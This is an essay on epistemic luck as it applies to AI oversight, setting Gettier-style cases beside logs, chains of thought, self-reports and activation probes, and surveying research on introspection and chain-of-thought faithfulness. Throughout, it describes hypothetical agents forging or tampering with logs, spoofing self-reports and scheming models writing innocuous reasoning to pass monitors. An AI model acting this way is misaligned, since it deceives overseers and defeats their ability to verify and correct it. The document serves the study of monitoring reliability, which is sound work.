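# Epistemic luck and the spoofing of AI monitoring signals

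## What is epistemic luck, and which signals do AI overseers read?

Epistemic luck occurs when a belief is true by accident, given how someone came to hold it. For example, an optimist believes, against every forecast, that the day will stay dry, and it does. Or a listener believes a liar who gets his facts wrong and so tells the truth by mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* includes both examples, and reports that until this century nearly every philosopher who worked on the subject thought such luck ruled out knowledge.

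People who supervise artificial intelligence (AI) face the same problem. A company may let an AI model work for hours as an agent, issuing commands, editing files and contacting other computers while nobody watches each step. The overseer, the person or team responsible for the system, forms beliefs about it from monitoring signals, which are outputs read as evidence of what the model did or of its internal state.

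Suppose an AI agent spends a night repairing a company's software, with permission to contact only two of the company's servers. The overseer then reads the log, an automatic record of events on the machine, and finds no unauthorised connections. She believes the agent made none, and she is right. But knowledge requires more than being right, and it is less clear that she knows, because the log could have looked the same if the recorder had broken or the agent had tampered with the record.

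### Justified true belief

On the traditional account, a person knows a proposition if and only if it is true, she believes it, and she has justification for believing it. The justification condition is meant to exclude guesses. A card player who likes jacks decides that the top card of a shuffled 32-card deck is the jack of hearts, and he is right. He did not know this, because he had no evidence and only a one in 32 chance of being right. The overseer has much better grounds for her belief, since her logging software has worked before and she read its output carefully.

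Infallibilists hold that knowledge requires evidence that guarantees the belief is true. Almost no belief about the outside world rests on such evidence, so most philosophers are fallibilists, who accept evidence that makes the belief highly probable. An overseer has to accept this weaker standard if she is to know anything about a model from its logs. But when evidence doesn't guarantee truth, a belief can have good evidence behind it and still be true for a reason unrelated to that evidence.

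Gettier (1963) made that point in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, where he argued against definitions of knowledge in Roderick Chisholm, A. J. Ayer, and perhaps Plato. He relied on two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that if she is justified in believing one proposition and validly deduces another from it, she is justified in believing that one too.

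In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. He has good reasons for his belief, and it is true, but it is true because of the coins in his own pocket, not the ones he counted. Gettier concluded that Smith does not have knowledge, and that justified true belief is therefore not enough for knowledge.

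An overseer can make Smith's mistake through no fault of her own. If someone has mislabelled the files, she may read the log of a different agent's run and conclude that last night's agent made no unauthorised connection. Her belief may be true and reasonable, but her evidence is about the wrong agent, as Smith's was about the wrong man.

A belief can be true by luck even when the reasoning behind it depends on no false belief. Requiring that the reasoning be free of false beliefs would exclude the cases of Smith, who falsely believed that Jones would get the job, and the overseer, who falsely believed that she had the right file. It would not exclude a case that Brian Skyrms published in 1967. Pete knows that matches of a certain brand have always lit when struck, and he knows that he is holding one of them, so he infers that it will light. This match is the first defective one, and friction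 alone could never ignite it, but a burst of radiation sets it off just as he strikes. Everything Pete relied on was true, but he was still right by luck. Anyone who trusts a monitor on its record is in a similar position, because a monitor that has always worked can still fail for the first time.

### A stopped clock, and a barn among fakes

Bertrand Russell had published a plainer case fifteen years before Gettier's paper. Cambridge University Press' *Knowing what knowing is* (2018) traces it to his *Human Knowledge* of 1948. In Russell's later retelling in *My Philosophical Development*, he looks at a stopped clock that he thinks is running, at a moment when its hands happen to be right. His belief about the time is true, but it isn't knowledge. Russell concluded only that some true beliefs are not knowledge, and he didn't discuss justification. Later writers added it. In the Internet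 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, a person has good reasons to trust a clock and reads noon from it, but the clock broke exactly twelve hours earlier. This version counts against justified true belief just as Gettier's cases do.

The other story that much of the later argument relies on comes from Goldman (1976), *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*. Henry is driving through the countryside with his son, naming things as they pass: a cow, a tractor, a silo, a barn. He has excellent eyesight, the barn is in full view, and there is little traffic. Most people would agree that he knows it is a barn. Goldman then adds that the district is full of papier-mâché facsimiles, façades with no back walls or interiors, which look exactly like barns from the road. Henry has only just entered the district and has not encountered any of them. The object he sees is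 a real barn, but if it had been a facsimile, he would have taken that for a barn too. Given this detail, Goldman thought, people are strongly inclined to withdraw the claim that Henry knows it is a barn.

Goldman saw that the justified-true-belief account cannot explain the change of mind. Henry's evidence is the same whether or not the façades exist, so on that account he should know in both versions or in neither. Goldman's own earlier theory, which requires the fact to cause the belief, cannot explain it either, because the barn does cause Henry's belief through ordinary sight.

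That last point separates Henry from the man with the clock. A stopped clock's hands no longer depend on the time, so the man's belief is true only by coincidence. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard calls this intervening luck. It is like a shot that one gust blows off course and a second gust blows back onto the target. Pritchard calls Henry's luck environmental. Henry's eyes and the light are normal, and he is looking at a real barn. He is like an archer who shoots straight through still air on a hillside where the wind hardly ever drops. *Real Knowledge Undermining Luck* describes environmental luck more generally as cases where things could very easily have turned out badly for the person because of their surroundings, but did not.

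For an overseer, a clean log from a broken recorder resembles the stopped-clock case, and an accurate log in a place where forged logs are common resembles the fake-barn case. Many philosophers think both kinds of luck destroy knowledge, but agreement is much firmer about the clock. Murata (2024), in *Epistemic luck in Goldman cases*, argues that environmental luck, the kind in the barn case, does not undermine knowledge in the way that intervening luck does. Murata traces the contrary view to a flaw in how Pritchard specifies the initial conditions that must stay fixed when one asks what else could have happened.

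### How close a mistake has to be

Goldman proposed that a person knows something only if she can tell the actual situation apart from every relevant alternative in which it is false. If every alternative counted as relevant, Henry could not meet this requirement, because he cannot rule out a demon that feeds him visions of barns. Someone therefore has to decide which alternatives count. Goldman asked whether a facsimile would be a relevant possibility if the only ones stood in Sweden, or if a single one had once stood there but no longer did. He declined to settle the matter, but suggested that people take an alternative more seriously the more likely it is and the more it resembles the actual situation, and that mere talk of demons can make them take demons seriously.

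Philosophers since then have mostly treated the question in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been. Philosophers can use the term to keep track of claims about what could or would have happened without believing that such worlds exist. A world is near if little would have to change for it to be the actual one. A world that differs only in that the overseer comes to work ten minutes later is near, while one in which she is dreaming the whole company is very far away. Nearness comes in degrees, and so does luck. A man whom a sniper's bullet misses by a centimetre is luckier than one whom it misses by a metre, because less would have had to change for him to die.

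The nearness of a possible error is different from its probability. In *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, Pritchard (2012) gives the example of a woman who holds a ticket in a lottery with very long odds. The draw has taken place, and she correctly believes that she has lost, though she has not heard the result. The chance that she is wrong is tiny, but very little would have had to be different for her ticket to win, and most people would say that she does not yet know she has lost. If she reads the result in a reliable newspaper, she does know, even though a misprint may be more likely than her winning was.

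Two conditions on knowledge make use of this machinery. Robert Nozick proposed the sensitivity condition in 1981: if the proposition were false, the person would not believe it by the same method. Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Pritchard later defended versions of the safety condition: the belief, formed by the same method, could not easily have been false. To test sensitivity one goes to the nearest world in which the proposition is false, however distant that is, and asks what the person believes there. To test safety one stays among the near worlds and looks for any in which the same method leads her into error. The man with the stopped clock fails on safety because he could easily have looked a few minutes earlier or later. (Statisticians also speak of a test's sensitivity, meaning the share of bad cases that it flags. That is a different quantity, and the name "detection rate" keeps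 the two apart.)

Both conditions mention a method because the way a belief is formed matters. The overseer formed hers by reading a log. If she had watched the agent all night instead, her belief might have been faultless. When she relies on a log, what would have happened, or could easily have happened, depends on where the log came from.

### Four signals and where they come from

Software outside the model usually writes the log. For example, the operating system records each command, or a network gateway records each connection. If the recorder runs on the machine where the agent works and the agent has broad permissions there, the agent may be able to alter the log. If the recorder runs on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach, the agent cannot alter existing entries and can influence new ones only by acting differently. Some records called logs are diaries that an agent keeps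 of its own work, in which case the model writes every entry the overseer reads.

The chain of thought is the text in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers or acts. The model generates it word by word, by the same process that generates the answer, and nothing in that process guarantees that this signal matches the computation behind the answer. On a hard problem, though, the model may need the written steps to make progress, which counts in the text's favour as evidence because it then has a use besides informing the reader.

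A self-report is a model's own statement about its states, reasons or past actions. The overseer usually gets one by asking a question, such as whether the model contacted any other server. The reply serves no purpose except to answer the question, and its accuracy depends on whether the model has the information and passes it on. Even an honest model may have no record of what it did six hours ago, or may never have known why it did it.

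An activation probe is a small classifier applied to a model's activations, the numbers that each of its layers computes as it processes text. Researchers train the probe on activations from many examples that they have labelled, say as honest or deceptive, then use it to score new runs. The model does not write the score and normally has no access to it, but anything that alters the model's internal processing, such as further training, can also alter the score. The probe detects whatever distinguished the researchers' two sets of examples, which may or may not be deception.

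A signal is useful only if it depends on what the model does, just as a clock is useful only if its reading depends on the time. Ranking these signals simply by how little the model influences them would therefore be a mistake. Influence is worrying when the model can change the reading without changing the fact it is meant to track. A model can always do this to a self-report. It can do it to a chain of thought to the extent that it doesn't need the written steps, and to a log only where the permissions allow. How far it can do it to a probe depends on how much control it has over its own activations, which is a question for experiment.

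### Spoofing, scheming and shift

Using that power is called spoofing the signal, which means making it show what it would show if something were true, whether or not it is. A spoofed signal can therefore be correct. For example, someone who wedges a clock's hands at noon has spoofed the clock, even though it shows the right time at noon.

Scheming is a model's strategic deception of its overseers in pursuit of goals they did not intend. A model that gives a wrong answer out of confusion or breaks a rule it has misread is not scheming. Scheming and spoofing are often discussed together, but either can occur alone. A scheming model can leave the log untouched when it has nothing to hide. A model with no hidden goals may spoof its self-report without planning to, if it learned in training that reporting success earns reward and so reports success regardless of the outcome.

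Signals can also go wrong without anyone interfering. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a monitor was tested and those in which it is used. For example, researchers may have trained a probe on short answers to quiz questions, while the overseer applies it to a night of programming. Engineers may have tested a recorder at ten connections a minute, then used it at ten thousand. The monitor may still work well in the new conditions, but the tests no longer give much reason to expect that it will.

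### What exactly the overseer believes

So far the overseer has had one belief, that the agent made no unauthorised connection. In practice she will want to conclude more from her clean page, and at least three propositions are in play:

- This log entry is true: the agent made no unauthorised connection, as the record shows.
- The model did nothing wrong in this run.
- The model is not scheming.

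A true log entry does not imply a clean run, and a clean run does not imply that the model isn't scheming, though it is easy to infer each from the one before. The agent may have contacted only the permitted servers and still have deleted a file it should have left alone. A model with hidden goals could behave impeccably all night because it had nothing to gain by doing otherwise. Conversely, a model that is not scheming can still do something wrong by mistake. The only valid inference among the three is from a clean run to a true entry, which is of little use to someone who starts from the log.

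Gettier's assumption about deduction therefore does not help the overseer. Smith could carry his justification over from premise to conclusion, but she needs different evidence at each step. For the entry, she needs a recorder that works and that nobody has tampered with. For the run, she also needs some assurance that the log, together with whatever else she reads, covers every way the agent could have misbehaved. The claim that the model is not scheming concerns its goals, which no connection log records. If that claim were false, the model would have a motive to make her signals look just as they do now.

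## Does a broken or forged signal give knowledge when it happens to be right?

Suppose the program that monitors an overseer's AI agent has crashed, but its dashboard still shows the last status it received, a green tile that reads "no violation". The agent breaks no rules that night, so the overseer is right when she sees the tile and believes there was no violation. She also has good reasons for her belief, because the program has worked for a year. But the tile would have been green whatever the agent did. Her belief is true by coincidence, like that of someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock, so most philosophers would say that she does not know there was no violation.

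A dead monitor is harder to notice than a stopped clock because it is right much more often. If the agent breaks a rule on one night in fifty, the tile is right on the other 49, or 98% of the time. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, makes the same point about medicine. If only 2% of patients have a disease, a detector that rarely reports it will usually be right, even if its output has little or no connection to the disease. When violations are rare, a long run of correct readings is weak evidence that a monitor works. The overseer needs a record that includes nights when the agent did break a rule, or when she planted a violation to see whether the tile turned red.

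Vandenburgh compares trust in such a detector with a well-known legal example. A bus has caused a crash, and a court must decide whether the company that runs 80% of the city's buses is liable. The company is probably responsible, but the 80% figure is no reason to stop looking for witnesses, because it has no direct bearing on which bus was in the crash. An overseer who knows how rarely her agent breaks rules has the same kind of evidence. She could be 98% confident before she looked at the dashboard, and the green tile gives her no reason to be more confident.

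### A forged reading that is true

*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) gives an example of a deliberately forged signal. A soldier in a tank is aiming at a building that is a lawful military target. Her data feed, which has been reliable in the past, shows people walking in front of it. An adversary has intercepted the feed and is sending false data so that she will hold her fire, but by chance civilians really are walking past. The soldier believes, with good reason, that there are civilians in front of the building, and her belief is true.

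Devitt treats this as a Gettier case and applies Nozick's account, on which a belief must track the facts to count as knowledge. The soldier's belief doesn't, because she would have believed that civilians were there even if the street had been empty. The adversary chose the forged data for its effect on her, regardless of whether civilians were there, so it matched the scene only by luck.

The purpose behind a forgery doesn't affect whether the soldier knows, since her feed is as disconnected from the street as a crashed program is from the agent. It does affect how often such a reading will be true. A program's crashes don't depend on how the agent behaves, but an agent is most likely to forge a clean log when it has something to hide. So a forged all-clear is usually worse evidence than one from a crashed monitor, even though the overseer sees the same green tile.

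A forged log can also be true because the forger's plan failed. Suppose an agent plans to contact a forbidden server and replaces that night's log in advance with one that shows no unauthorised connections. If the server then refuses the connection, the log is accurate, but only because the agent's attempt failed.

### A detector that reads the wrong feature

A detector can respond to the wrong thing even when it isn't broken and nobody has interfered with it. Vandenburgh's main example, taken from 2021 work by Alex DeGrave and colleagues, is a hospital that trains a model to recognise Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The images of infected patients come from one public collection and those of uninfected patients from another. The two collections differ in other ways, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders, and the model learns to use those differences. It does very well in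 tests, but when it correctly diagnoses a patient, part of the reason may be how the patient was positioned.

Vandenburgh points out that the luck has a different source here than in the stopped clock case. Reading a clock is a good way to find out the time, but the man's clock had stopped. The Covid detector is working as it was trained to, so the luck comes from the method itself. Repairing the detector would not help because nothing in it is broken, so the hospital would have to train a different one.

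An activation probe can have the same problem. Suppose researchers train a probe on examples of honest and deceptive answers, and the deceptive ones happen to be longer. The probe may learn to measure length. If it then gives a short, honest answer a low score for deception, the overseer will correctly believe that the answer is honest, but the score was low because the answer was short.

Researchers can test a detector for this problem by changing the irrelevant and relevant features separately. DeGrave and colleagues produced images that combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients, and the model did worse on them. Vandenburgh suggests a similar test for a model that identifies gulls by the water behind them. The model is shown a warbler, a small land bird, in front of the same water. If it calls the warbler a gull, its correct identifications of gulls were unsafe,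 because it would have misidentified a very similar picture.

An irrelevant influence is not a problem, however, if it cannot change the answer. Vandenburgh gives the example of a program that receives two numbers, x and y, each 0 or 1, and has to report the value of x. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and reports that x is 1 if z is greater than 0.5. Since z is 0 when x is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when x is 1, y affects the calculation but never the answer, and someone who relies on the program is not relying on luck. An overseer who learns that her probe responds to length as well as deception still needs to find out whether a difference in length could reverse the result.

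### When the model could not easily have misbehaved

The safety condition explains why these people lack knowledge. The agent could easily have broken a rule, the street could easily have been empty, and the patient could easily have been sitting differently. The condition has more trouble if the agent is so stably well behaved that it would have broken a rule only if a great deal had been different. Even if the monitor has crashed, there is then no nearby possibility in which the overseer sees the green tile and is wrong. Her belief is safe, but it still seems that she can't know how the agent behaved by looking at the output of a crashed program.

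The sensitivity condition gives the expected answer that she doesn't know, since she would have believed the same thing if the agent had misbehaved. But it also implies that people lack knowledge in ordinary cases where they seem to have it, which is one reason many philosophers turned to the safety condition.

Wolfgang Schwarz (2020) argues in the blog post *Epistemic luck* that the problem is general, because any true belief about something that could not easily have been otherwise is safe, however the person arrived at it. He imagines a mid-nineteenth-century astronomer who uses Newton's laws to work out whether two asteroids will collide. The laws correctly predict that they won't, but get their paths wrong, and the real reason the asteroids will miss each other involves general relativity. The astronomer's belief is true and based on good reasons, and it is safe because no small change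 would have made the asteroids collide, but Schwarz thinks it is still not knowledge.

Pritchard, who defends the safety condition, has a case in which the belief is even more secure. Temp judges the temperature of a room by looking at a thermometer, which is broken and fluctuates at random. A helper hidden in the room controls the heating and, whenever Temp looks at the thermometer, adjusts the temperature to match the reading. Temp's beliefs are always true, and he has no reason to suspect anything. Pritchard thinks Temp still doesn't know the temperature, because the temperature follows the reading when the reading should follow the temperature.

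An overseer could be in a similar position. Suppose a network gateway that she has never heard of blocks every forbidden connection, while the program that should record such connections has crashed. Her dashboard always shows that the agent made none, and the gateway ensures that this is always right. If someone switched the gateway off, the dashboard would look the same. In the case of the robustly well-behaved agent, the agent's own dispositions keep the dashboard right. The risk of error is low in both cases, so a condition that only limits that risk will not explain what is missing.

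### An ability condition

Pritchard solves this by adding a second condition to safety: the belief's truth must be a product of the person's cognitive ability. By an ability he means a reliable disposition to form true beliefs that fits with the person's other ways of forming beliefs. Temp fails this condition because his beliefs are true thanks to the helper. The overseer seems to fail it too, because her belief is true thanks to the agent's good behaviour, which neither she nor her monitor detected.

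It is hard to say how much the ability has to contribute. Temp reads the thermometer correctly and the overseer reads her dashboard correctly, so both might have knowledge if ability only had to play some part in forming the belief. A stricter version requires ability to be the main explanation of why the belief is true. Pritchard argues that different cases require opposite adjustments to this version, so no adjustment will satisfy all of them. The stricter version would also be awkward for oversight in general, since an overseer with an excellent monitor owes most of her success to the engineers who built it.

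One solution is to treat the monitor as part of the overseer's ability. Someone reading a thermometer can reliably find out the temperature only if the thermometer works, however good her eyesight is. On this view, the overseer has the relevant ability only if her monitor can respond to violations, so she lacks it when the monitor is dead.

### Safety over more propositions

Other philosophers have tried to widen the safety condition. Pritchard uses the example of Mathema, who multiplies 12 by 13 on a calculator and gets 156. The calculator is broken and produces numbers at random. Since 12 × 13 is necessarily 156, his belief could not have been false. But the calculator could easily have shown 157, and he would have believed that instead. Pritchard concludes that safety must cover every belief the person could easily have formed on the same basis, including beliefs in other propositions.

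This deals with the calculator because its output varies, whereas the crashed dashboard is always green. If the agent is robustly well behaved, the overseer could not easily have formed a false belief about its conduct by looking at the tile. Her belief is unsafe only if we also count something else she believes on the same basis, such as her false belief that the monitor checked tonight's run.

Zhao argues in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety* that nobody has found a satisfactory rule for which beliefs to count. Pritchard's rule counts beliefs formed on the same basis, while Timothy Williamson's counts beliefs in similar propositions formed on a similar basis. Both depend on how one describes the basis. If the overseer's basis is "the green tile on tonight's run", very few beliefs count, and lucky ones may pass as safe. If it is "this company's monitoring software", many more count, and a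 fault in the monitoring of an unrelated agent could deprive her of knowledge about this one.

Zhao then presents two cases that he thinks no rule can handle together. In the first, which he takes from José Zalabardo, Roger correctly believes that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, does not secretly keep disembodied brains and feed them the experiences of ordinary life. He believes this because his friend Novak, who works there, told him. But Novak wrongly thinks that MI6 does keep the brains, and he lied to protect the secret. Roger is right only because Novak's lie was based on a mistake. His belief is nevertheless safe, because nobody has the technology to keep such brains and Novak is reliable on every other subject.

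A defender of wider safety can argue that Roger's belief is unsafe by also counting his belief that Novak means what he says, which could easily have been false. Zhao's other case raises a problem for this argument. Stella, a teacher, privately believes in creationism. She prepares her lessons from reliable sources and teaches her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, which her school requires her to pretend to believe. Most philosophers agree that her pupils gain knowledge, yet they too could easily be wrong about whether she means what she says. The defender must therefore either count such beliefs and deny that the pupils have knowledge, or leave them out and accept that Roger's lucky belief is safe.

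The same problem arises with the overseer's beliefs about her monitor. Suppose the engineers have replaced her usual program with an equally good one and not told her. She falsely believes that the old program produced the reading, but this doesn't prevent the reading from giving her knowledge. If the program had crashed, her false belief that it had checked the run would prevent it. A defender of wider safety needs a reason to count the second false belief and ignore the first.

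The obvious reason is that only the replacement program's reading depends on what the agent did. The same difference separates Zhao's two cases. Stella teaches whatever her sources support, while Novak would have denied that MI6 kept the brains whether or not it did. But this explanation relies on the connection between the source and the fact, so it is unclear what the wider safety condition adds.

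Schwarz's account of luck also drops the appeal to nearby worlds. He points out that people always rely on assumptions to get from evidence to a conclusion. If an assumption is false, and the evidence does not support the conclusion without it, the conclusion will probably be false. A person who turns out to be right anyway has been lucky. The overseer assumes that her monitor is running. Given that it has crashed, the green tile is no evidence, even if the agent could not easily have misbehaved.

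But his account has a gap when violations are rare. If the overseer knows that the agent breaks a rule on only one night in fifty, her belief is probably true even given the crash, and she is not very lucky to be right. She may then know from the agent's record and learn nothing from the tile. Or the record may be only statistical evidence, like the company's share of the city's buses, and not give her knowledge either. Either way, she needs to ask what would still support her belief if the signal had nothing to do with the agent.

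### Do self-reports depend on what they describe?

Researchers can test whether a signal depends on what it describes by changing the thing described and seeing whether the signal changes. Self-reports need this test because a model can describe itself correctly without examining itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer-based language model. This is true, but the model may have learned the phrase in training, in which case it would say the same thing whatever its design was.

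Lindsey works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and his experiments first appeared in 2025. He requires an introspective report to be accurate and grounded, meaning that it causally depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report. The influence must also be internal, so a model that works out its state by reading its own earlier output does not qualify. Finally, before the model reports a state, it must represent the fact that it is in that state. Lindsey's experiments test this last requirement only indirectly.

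In his method, concept injection, the experimenter records a model's activations as it is about to respond to a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracts its average activations for other words. The difference is a pattern of numbers that represents bread. In a new conversation, the experimenter tells the model that someone may inject a thought into its activations, adds the pattern in some trials but not others, and asks whether the model detects anything. The model succeeds if it says yes and names the concept. It must say yes before it has used the word, so that it cannot have inferred the answer from its own text.

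Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective injection strength and layer. None of Anthropic's publicly released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. So when Opus 4.1 reported a thought, the report depended on the injection, which is real evidence of grounding. But it failed in most trials, and sometimes it denied noticing anything while the concept appeared in its answer. In one case, it reported no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injection.

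Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to what an overseer might ask, because it concerns the model's past actions. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Normally the model said it was an accident. But when he had also injected the pattern for bread into its activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as its own. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier internal states, which is better than a fixed denial, but it was still wrong about what the model had done, since Lindsey had written the word.

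*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the injection test on models whose weights are public, and reports moderate detection and no false positives across several ways of asking. The ability appears only after the later stages of training. Before those stages, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model reported a thought in about 40% of trials whether or not one had been injected, so its reports carried no information.

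The same study gives a reason to distrust a model's "no". The trained model detected only 10.8% of weaker injections. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, it detected 63.8%, and false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. They suggest that training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this habit suppresses correct reports. A "no" from the unmodified model was therefore almost as uninformative as a tile that is always green. If half of all trials contain an injection, that "no" lowers the probability of one only from 50% to about 47%. A "yes" was much stronger evidence, because the unmodified model had no false positives.

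Researchers disagree about what a correct "yes" shows. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) attributes success on its yes-or-no test to a side effect of injections, which shift a model's answers to all yes-or-no questions. Lindsey had checked for this in Opus 4.1 by asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and injections did not make it say yes more often. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises a different objection, that a model which only detects an anomaly will pass Lindsey's test without identifying the anomaly as internal. It proposes comparing injections with equally strange changes to the prompt. A model that only detects anomalies should report both as injections, while one that introspects should pick out the changes to its internal state.

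A model that detects the injection may still be guessing at its content. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open models and found that the models could detect that something had happened even when they could not reliably identify it. In such cases they tended to name common, concrete things, such as an apple. A model that answers "apple" whenever it can't identify a thought will be right by luck, like a stopped clock, when the experimenter has injected "apple". A reader of that report could know that something disturbed the model, but not what it was.

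Models also explain why their actions worked, and these explanations describe something outside the model. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested language models on compiler optimisation, where a program's speed depends on hardware behaviour that the model can barely observe. The models often improved the result while giving a coherent but wrong account of the cause, and their success rate was 31 percentage points higher than their rate of correct explanation. When they tuned the settings of a learning algorithm, where they could observe more, the rate of correct explanation was 30 points higher than the success rate. The estimated difference between the two tasks is imprecise (95% interval 33 to 91 points), and the comparison covers only those two tasks. Still, an overseer who sees that a fix worked should not assume that the model's explanation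 is correct.

### Do chains of thought include what influenced the answer?

Researchers have mostly tested chains of thought by adding a hint, such as "I think the answer is A", to a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to A, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues found that models often used such hints without mentioning them.

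Scott Emmons and colleagues replied the same year that such failures occur when the model doesn't need the chain of thought. If it can settle on an answer immediately, the written reasoning may be a justification added afterwards. They argued that when the model needs the text to reach the answer, its reasoning becomes visible, and in their experiments monitors caught nearly everything.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested that claim on harder problems. In one, a model had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. The researchers counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without it.

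They then removed one fact at a time. Let p₁ be the share of responses with the correct diagnosis when the fact is in the prompt, and p₀ the share when it is not. The fraction

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is then a lower bound on the share of correct responses that the fact influenced. For example, if the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, then R is 0.2, so the fact influenced at least a fifth of the correct responses. If the written reasoning uses the fact less often than that, it is leaving out something that mattered.

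For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct responses for which the reasoning was necessary, and a patient-record field about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a reason. A second model judged whether each chain of thought used a fact, and the researchers agreed with its labels in 93% to 95% of the cases they checked by hand.

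Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model needed the written reasoning for some other part of the problem, such as converting units, and took the patient's sex into account only at the last moment. They held the earlier reasoning fixed and added the fact at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore went through the written reasoning, although a reader would not have found it there.

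The result is limited because the tasks were harmless, the largest model had 31 billion parameters, and the method assumes that a fact with a measurable effect is important enough for the model to mention. The result is also compatible with Emmons and colleagues' finding. Bürger and colleagues expect a chain of thought to become informative when the thing the overseer is looking for takes the model many consecutive steps. A complicated plan to deceive might need such steps, but a slight bias in a diagnosis does not.

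The method also shows only how many responses a fact influenced, not which ones. Suppose an overseer reads one of Qwen3-8B's correct diagnoses, sees no use of the patient's sex in the reasoning, and concludes that the patient's sex made no difference. She may well be right, but the reasoning would almost certainly have shown no use of it even if it had made a difference.

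## Would the overseer have believed the same thing if the model had misbehaved?

The sensitivity condition gave the expected answer about the crashed dashboard, and an overseer can also apply it to monitors that are still running. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fred Dretske in 1970 and Robert Nozick in 1981 each based a theory of knowledge on what would have happened if the belief were false. Dretske required that the person would not have had her reasons for believing a proposition P if P were false. Nozick's better-known version required that, if P were false, she would not believe it by the method M that she actually used.

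Nozick added a second condition, that if P were true, the overseer would believe it by M. She fails this condition if her monitor turns red at random on half of the nights when the agent behaves well, because on those nights she would not believe that it had behaved well. Nozick said that a belief tracks the truth when it meets both conditions.

The clause about method deals with cases like Nozick's grandmother, who sees her grandson on a visit and can tell that he is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, and she would have believed them. She would have believed he was well either way, but having seen him, she surely knows it. The condition gives this answer if we hold her method fixed, because if he had been ill and she had looked at him, she would have noticed.

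The same clause helps the overseer. Suppose that if the agent had contacted a forbidden server, the security team would have taken the log offline and told her that the night was uneventful. She would have been wrong because she trusted the security team, so the error doesn't count against what she learned by reading the log.

If the overseer's method were "reading an accurate log", holding her method fixed would make the condition trivial, because nobody can go wrong by that method. Nozick avoided this by treating methods as the same if the person using them could not tell them apart by how things seem to her. A forged log and an accurate one look alike, so the condition also covers what the overseer would have believed on reading a forgery.

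### Three beliefs from one clean page

The overseer's belief that the log entry is true may well be sensitive if we treat it as a belief about the agent's connections. In the nearest world where the belief is false, the agent has contacted a third server. If a gateway on a separate machine writes the log and the agent cannot reach that machine, the log would have shown the connection and the overseer would have seen it.

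Her belief that the entry is accurate, however, is not sensitive, because if the entry had been inaccurate, the page would still have shown no unauthorised connections and she would still have trusted it. Yet she could deduce that the entry is accurate from what it says and what she knows about the connections. Requiring knowledge to be sensitive therefore conflicts with closure, the principle that people can extend their knowledge by deduction.

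The belief that the model did nothing wrong could be false in many ways, but its sensitivity depends only on the nearest one. Suppose the log would show a mistyped server address but not a deleted file. If the agent's most likely mistake was to mistype an address, the overseer's belief is sensitive, even though she would have missed a deletion. If the agent had been working all night among files it was supposed to leave alone, the nearest mistake might have been a deletion, and her belief would not be sensitive. This difference is odd, because her belief is about the whole run and she has no evidence about the files in either case.

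The overseer's belief that the model is not scheming fails this test if a competent schemer would have produced the same signals. Such a model would keep the log clean where it could, write an innocuous chain of thought and give a reassuring self-report, and the overseer would still conclude that it was not scheming. Adding more signals helps only if at least one of them would have looked different had the model been scheming.

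This argument depends on the schemer's competence. If this model would have been a clumsy schemer, it would have given itself away, so the overseer's belief is sensitive. The nearest scheming version of a model presumably has the same abilities as the actual one, so the argument gets stronger as models become more capable, unless monitors improve as well. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, provides some evidence for this. METR gave agents a second task alongside an ordinary one, and had another model review their actions and flag any agent pursuing a different task. The reviewer's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models.

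A belief can be insensitive without being doubtful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone in a coffee shop who believes that he is not at home in bed having a lifelike dream of one. If he were dreaming, he would still believe this. Few people doubt where they are because of this, since the possibility of such a dream is remote. Scheming is harder to dismiss, and AI companies consider it likely enough to test for it.

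### Ten thousand runs

Nozick's condition gives only a yes or a no, and it depends entirely on the nearest way of being wrong. Sherrilyn Roush's book *Tracking Truth* replaces his counterfactuals with probabilities. A review also titled *Tracking Truth* (Arló-Costa, 2006) describes the book as an attempt to repair alleged defects in Nozick's account. In outline, Roush's view is that a person knows P only if she is very likely to believe it given that it is true, and very likely not to believe it given that it is false. Each way P might be false therefore counts in proportion to its probability.

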